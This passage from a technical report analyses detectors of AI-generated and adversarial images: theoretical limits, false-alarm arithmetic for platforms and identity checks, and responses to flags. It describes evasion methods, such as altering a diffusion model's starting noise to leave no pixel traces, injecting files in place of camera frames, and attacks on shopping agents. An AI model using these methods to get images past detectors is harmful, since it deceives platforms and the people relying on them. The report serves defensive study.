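|---|---|---|
| Harmless photograph | Should pass, but false alarms can be very common on unfamiliar photographs | Usually passes, though compression can cause false alarms |
| Harmless generated image | Blocked if the detector works as intended | Usually passes, unless the detector has learned decoder traces |
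| Photograph with adversarial noise | Usually passes, since no generator made it | Often caught if the file is not heavily compressed and the attacker has not adapted |
| Adversarial image from latent diffusion | Often caught if the generator is familiar and the attacker has not adapted | Likely to be caught if it also contains pixel noise, otherwise uncertain |

Hardening a detector does not help with the second and third rows, because the detector still judges only where an image came from. A detector of the attack handles those rows better, and it is the only one of the two defences that could work alone for an operator who wants to accept harmless generated images. It is weakest on the last row, which contains the images that a generated-image detector was supposed to stop.

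Using both kinds of detector could make some attacks harder. Attackers commonly add pixel noise to get a generated image past a generated-image detector, and a detector of the attack can look for that noise. For example, all 1,002 ImageCLEF portraits passed Effort as real, but Effort's response to the median filter revealed most of them as attacks. An attacker can avoid leaving these traces by changing only the starting noise, as Zhou and colleagues did, because the generator then produces the whole picture and the attacker adds nothing to the pixels afterwards. An operator who blocks every image that either detector flags also gets the false alarms of both.

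## Theory and arithmetic: what a detection filter can guarantee

Tests of particular detectors cannot rule out a much better one in the future. A few mathematical results apply to every possible detector and so limit what any filter can guarantee, although they reveal less about today's filters than some of the papers' titles suggest. In many settings, the number of harmless images a filter would block is the tighter limit, and it can be calculated with multiplication alone.

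### The gap between photographs and generated images

No detector can separate two kinds of image that are statistically alike. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart they are. Take any test that answers yes or no for each image, and compare the share of generated images that get a yes with the share of photographs that do. TV is the largest difference that any such test could produce. It is 0 if the two kinds are identical and 1 if some test separates them perfectly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on text detection, also gives it as a formula, which for digital images is

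TV = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the image x among photographs and among generated images. A detector with a fixed threshold is a test of this kind, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The best curve that the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 once it gets there. The area under it gives

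AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The paper is about text, but the proof holds for any two sources, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the same bound to images.

The first inequality is stricter for a filter that must keep false alarms rare. With a TV of 0.5, a filter that flags 1% of photographs can catch at most 51% of generated images. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

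*Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) states that compressing, resizing or otherwise processing an image never lowers the smallest error that an ideal detector could achieve. A flawed detector may still do better on the processed image, as AEROBLADE and similar detectors did when light JPEG compression damaged an attacker's alterations.

An operator can do better by judging several images together. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that the TV between sets of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the sources are identical. Suppose half of a generator's images have a fault that photographs never have, and the other half are statistically identical to photographs. For one image, TV is 0.5. The chance that five generated images all lack the fault is 1 in 32, so TV for sets of five is 0.97.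 Sadasivan and colleagues object that samples are often correlated and that a defender may have only one or two. An attacker who has to try many versions of an image gives the defender much more evidence than one who needs a single successful upload.

### What better generators do to the limit

If a generator copied the distribution of photographs exactly, TV would be 0. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detector could then do better than always guessing the more common kind of image. Even without an exact copy, a better generator would lower the limit on detection if it reduced TV.

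Sadasivan and colleagues present that last step as an assumption and support it with two experiments on text. In one, larger networks came closer to an artificial language for which the team could calculate TV exactly. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human writing, though the team had to reduce the vocabulary to five symbols to estimate TV. Nobody can calculate TV directly for full-size photographs because there are too many possible images.

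An operator can therefore use the bound to work out what follows from a small TV, but not to find out whether TV is small. The bound is more informative in reverse, because a good detection result proves a minimum TV. An AUROC of 0.99 requires a TV of at least 0.86. On AIGI-26, the best retrained detector found 87.3% of the generated images at a false positive rate of 10.3%, so TV was at least 0.77. The real and generated images therefore differed even though detection was near chance before retraining. However, TV counts every difference between two collections, including differences in how researchers resized the files, so this figure may not reflect traces of generation alone.

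There is also reason to expect a large TV for latent diffusion in particular. A typical Stable Diffusion latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which the decoder turns into 786,432 pixel values. The decoder can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and a camera would almost never produce one of them because its sensor noise is random. Sadasivan and colleagues discuss a similar argument about text, based on the limited number of random seeds a generator can start from. They reply that the difference exists in theory but that no detector could find it in a reasonable time. An image detector can at least search for a matching latent, though an attacker can move the image out of the decoder's range by changing a few pixels afterwards.

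Aczel and colleagues also measured how close small generators come to the limit. They trained a diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained detectors on the results. The strongest detector, a fully retrained ResNet-18, was nearly perfect on most collections. Very simple pictures were the hardest to detect, because the generator learned to copy them almost exactly. On a set of medical scans, all the detectors became very accurate at 128 by 128 pixels, the largest size tested. These generators are far weaker than commercial ones, but the improvement with image size is encouraging for a filter that receives full-resolution files.

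### The price of robustness

A detector also has to keep its verdict when an image changes slightly. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derive a limit for detectors with this property. They add random noise of size σ to the detector's internal description of an image and require the verdict to stay the same almost every time. Let W be the average distance between real and fake images in that description, after pairing them up as closely as possible. For Gaussian noise, the limit is approximately

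AUROC ≤ 1/2 + ψ − ψ²/2, with ψ = erf(W / (2√2 · σ))

The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so ψ replaces TV in the earlier formula. The two groups of images overlap more as the noise a detector has to tolerate increases, which lowers the best possible AUROC. It is about 0.95 when the noise is half as large as W, 0.81 when the noise equals W, and 0.68 when the noise is twice as large as W.

Saberi and colleagues checked this on swapped faces from FaceForensics++. They trained detectors with increasing amounts of noise, and the AUROC fell as tolerance rose. The RobustCLIP trial showed the same pattern: the more robust detector did worse when there was no attack. But W depends on the detector's design. A description that places real and fake images further apart can tolerate more noise at the same AUROC, so the trade-off does not set one fixed limit for all detectors. The theorem also covers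 only random noise, which is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The best-known limit on adversarial-input detectors comes from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021). Tramèr proves that detecting an attack and classifying the input correctly despite it are almost equally hard if computing time does not matter. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

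The proof treats the filter and the victim model as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the copy. From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2. Given an image x̂, which may have been attacked, the classifier works as follows:

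1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label.
3. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the system is robust up to 8 steps out of 255 and an attacker has changed a clean photograph x by at most 4 steps to produce x̂. The search in the second step will always find an accepted image, because x itself lies within 4 steps of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ is also within 4 steps of x̂, so it is at most 8 steps from x. The system is robust at that distance and accepted x′, so the label must be correct.

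The search makes the classifier too slow to use in practice. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each value by up to 4 steps in either direction gives up to 9 to the power of 150,528 candidates, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any neighbour within ε/2 gets a different label.

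Even so, the result is a useful check on published claims. Tramèr reviewed 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Feature squeezing, for example, implied 67% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs at a distance where the best classifier reached 54%. On a set of small images, a detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the developers had not attacked their detectors hard enough than that these simple detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough, and later attacks did break many of them.

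Better computing might in principle make robust classification easier, which would weaken this argument. But Tramèr points to evidence that robust classification is limited by a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier kept 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8 steps.

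### Why the theorem does not settle unrestricted attacks

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two changes of at most ε/2 add up to at most ε. Pixel norms obey it, so the theorem covers norm-bounded attacks. Tramèr notes that adversarial patches do not meet this requirement. If the size of a change means the area of one patch, two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the area.

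An unrestricted attack only has to produce images that look natural, and that condition does not define a distance. Even "looks the same as the original" does not define one, because many invisible changes in a row can add up to a visible change. AdvDiff images also have no original to measure from.

Choosing a very large ε does not help. DiffAttack changed at least one pixel value by 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε would have to be at least that large to cover it. But if a photograph of a cat and one of a dog have no very dark or very bright pixels, no pixel value need differ by more than 0.84 between them. A system robust at that distance would have to reject the dog photograph or call it a cat, because the dog photograph counts as an altered copy of the cat one. It would also have to accept the dog photograph as a harmless picture of a dog. No system can do both, so this kind of robustness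 is impossible at that distance.

A defender against latent diffusion attacks only needs to stop the large changes that an attacker would make, which is less demanding. The theorem neither implies nor rules out a detector that can do this. A generated-image detector may do it without solving the classification problem, because it can reject an AdvDiff image of a mushroom as generated without identifying the mushroom. However, it also rejects every harmless image generated the same way.

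### One million uploads

That price is easy to calculate. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 images, of which 200,000 are harmless generated images, 100 are attacks made with latent diffusion and the other 799,900 are photographs. The detector catches 95% of all generated images, whether harmless or adversarial, and wrongly flags 1% of photographs. It flags

- 190,000 harmless generated images,
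- 7,999 photographs,
- 95 attacks.

That makes 198,094 flags, and about one in 2,085 is an attack. Suppose a second channel of the same size is meant to receive only camera images, and it gets 999,900 photographs and 100 attacks. The table compares the two channels at two false positive rates for photographs.

| Channel | False positive rate on photographs | Total flags | Attacks among them | Flags per attack |
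|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform | 1% | 198,094 | 95 | 2,085 |
| Open platform | 0.01% | 190,175 | 95 | 2,002 |
| Camera images only | 1% | 10,094 | 95 | 106 |
| Camera images only | 0.01% | about 195 | 95 | 2 |

A hundredfold improvement in the detector hardly changes anything on the open platform, because nearly all the images flagged there are correctly flagged as generated but are not attacks. Even a perfect detector would raise 200,100 flags for 100 attacks. Its AUROC would be 1 for telling generated images from photographs, but only 0.9 for telling attacks from harmless uploads, because one harmless upload in five would get the same score as an attack.

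On the camera channel, the same improvement turns a nearly useless alarm into one that is right about half the time. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula for the share of flags that are correct:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of all images that are the kind being sought, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate. When such images are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on FPR than on TPR. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble whose FPR was 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, but only 13% of the ensemble's.

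A false positive rate of 0.01% is far below what most published tests can measure. A detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 30,000 photographs for an operator to be 95% confident that its true rate was 0.01% or lower. OmniGen, one of the newer benchmarks, has 1,000 photographs. Measured false positive rates on unfamiliar photographs have often been tens of per cent.

The camera channel also has to be free of generated images. If 1,000 of the million harmless pictures came from phones that pass photographs through a similar decoder, the number of flags would rise from 195 to about 1,145.

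All these figures assume that the attackers ignore the detector. If they adapted and the detector caught only 30 of the 100 attacks, the number of flags on the open platform would fall only from 198,094 to 198,029, so the operator could not tell from the flag count that most attacks were getting through.

### How many uploads are generated

There seems to be no published figure for the share of all images uploaded to a large platform that are AI-generated. The closest is from *Synthetic Politics* (2025), which found that 12.33% of the images in election posts on X were AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of them, so the share probably varies greatly between accounts. For text, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 sample of 10,000 webpages, one in ten showed signs of AI writing or substantial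 AI editing.

The invented share of 20% is therefore higher than the nearest measurement, but the conclusion does not depend on that share. If harmless generated images made up 12.33% of uploads, the open platform would get 125,996 flags, or 1,326 per attack. If they made up 1%, it would get 19,494, or 205 per attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, harmless generated images become the main source of flags once they make up slightly more than 1% of uploads.

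Users do not always decide whether their pictures are AI-generated. *Unwanted AI images are freaking people out* (Foley, 2026) describes complaints that platforms had generated or edited users' photographs without their consent. A change in an operator's own software could therefore raise the share of generated images on its platform.

### Where blocking generated images is a sensible rule

Blocking makes sense where a harmless user has no reason to send a generated image. Remote identity checks are the clearest case, since an applicant has to show a real face and real documents. The US standards institute NIST covers these checks in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, and the 2025 revision adds controls for forged media and injection attacks.

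In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a digital file into the system in place of the camera's picture. Carta, who edits the European specification on the subject, distinguishes this from a presentation attack, in which someone holds a mask, a print or a screen up to the camera. A portrait altered with Adv-Diffusion keeps its decoder traces if the attacker injects the file, but may lose most of them if the attacker shows it to a camera. A generated-image detector is therefore better suited to injection attacks, and the system also needs a spoof detector for presentation attacks.

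Identity checks also have to let real people through. The European specification, published in Sweden by SIS as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), includes tests of whether a system classifies legitimate users correctly. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the laboratory iBeta began testing products against the specification in June 2026, and an international standard should follow in 2027.

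Fixed cameras, such as those at a factory gate, are similar. If a frame carries decoder traces, someone has probably inserted it between the camera and the victim model, or new camera software has started to generate detail. The operator can test the detector on thousands of ordinary frames from the same camera, so the false positive rate is much easier to measure than on a public website.

The operator can also use signed records instead of relying on detection. As Jia and colleagues explain, a device or program attaches a cryptographic signature, which lets a recipient check whether anyone has changed the protected information since. If the camera signs every frame, the system can refuse any frame without a valid signature, and the detector becomes a second line of defence. Neither measure stops a printed patch, because the frame showing it is a real photograph.

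Blocking generated images on open platforms would conflict with what many users come there to do. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examines the rules of 40 popular social media platforms, including art communities such as DeviantArt. Many platforms label generated images instead of removing them, with mixed success. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* summarises a test from March 2026 in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but labelling had significant gaps for other combinations of platform and generator. Labels inform people, but they do not protect a victim model that still processes the image.

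Shopping agents face the same difficulty. An agent that ignored every flagged listing would protect its user from TRAP, but it might also miss the best offer, because some honest sellers use a generator to tidy up their photographs. It would do better to choose based on facts that the picture cannot change, such as the price, the specifications and the returns policy.

### What a flag should trigger

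Refusing every flagged image is worthwhile only if one attack would do more damage than all the wrongful refusals made for each attack caught. On the invented open platform, one attack would have to do more than 2,084 times as much damage as one wrongful refusal. On the camera channel, the factor is 105 at a false positive rate of 1% and about 1 at 0.01%. A bank that checks identities might accept a factor of 105, especially if a rejected applicant can try again or visit a branch.

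*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about fraud. More false alarms may be acceptable for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but if only 0.1% are attacks, that share falls to 8.3%. A shopping agent could follow this advice by running the detector only before it pays.

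Where refusing every flagged image would be too disruptive, a flag can trigger a second check that looks for the attack itself. Suppose this check recognises 80% of the flagged attacks and wrongly stops 5% of the flagged harmless images. On the open platform, it would reduce 198,094 flags to about 9,976, of which 76, or one in 131, would be attacks. But 24 of the 100 attacks would then get through instead of 5. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Jia and colleagues warn that signals which seem independent can fail together, and two detectors built on CLIP could easily do so.

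A second classifier with a different architecture could serve as this check. AdvDiff images made to fool ResNet-50 rarely fooled ViT-B, so the two models would have disagreed on roughly four fifths of them. Classifiers also often disagree on harmless images that are difficult to classify. If each model gets a tenth of ordinary photographs wrong, they could disagree on up to a fifth, so this check works better on flagged images than on all uploads. An attacker who knows about the second model can try to fool both.

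Human review is limited mainly by time. At 30 seconds per image, 198,094 flags would take about 1,650 hours to review, 10,094 would take 84 hours, and 195 would take less than two hours. A reviewer working through the largest set would see an attack about once every 17 hours, and few people stay alert that long. Reviewers should spend their time checking the victim model's answer rather than repeating the detector's judgement of whether the image is generated.
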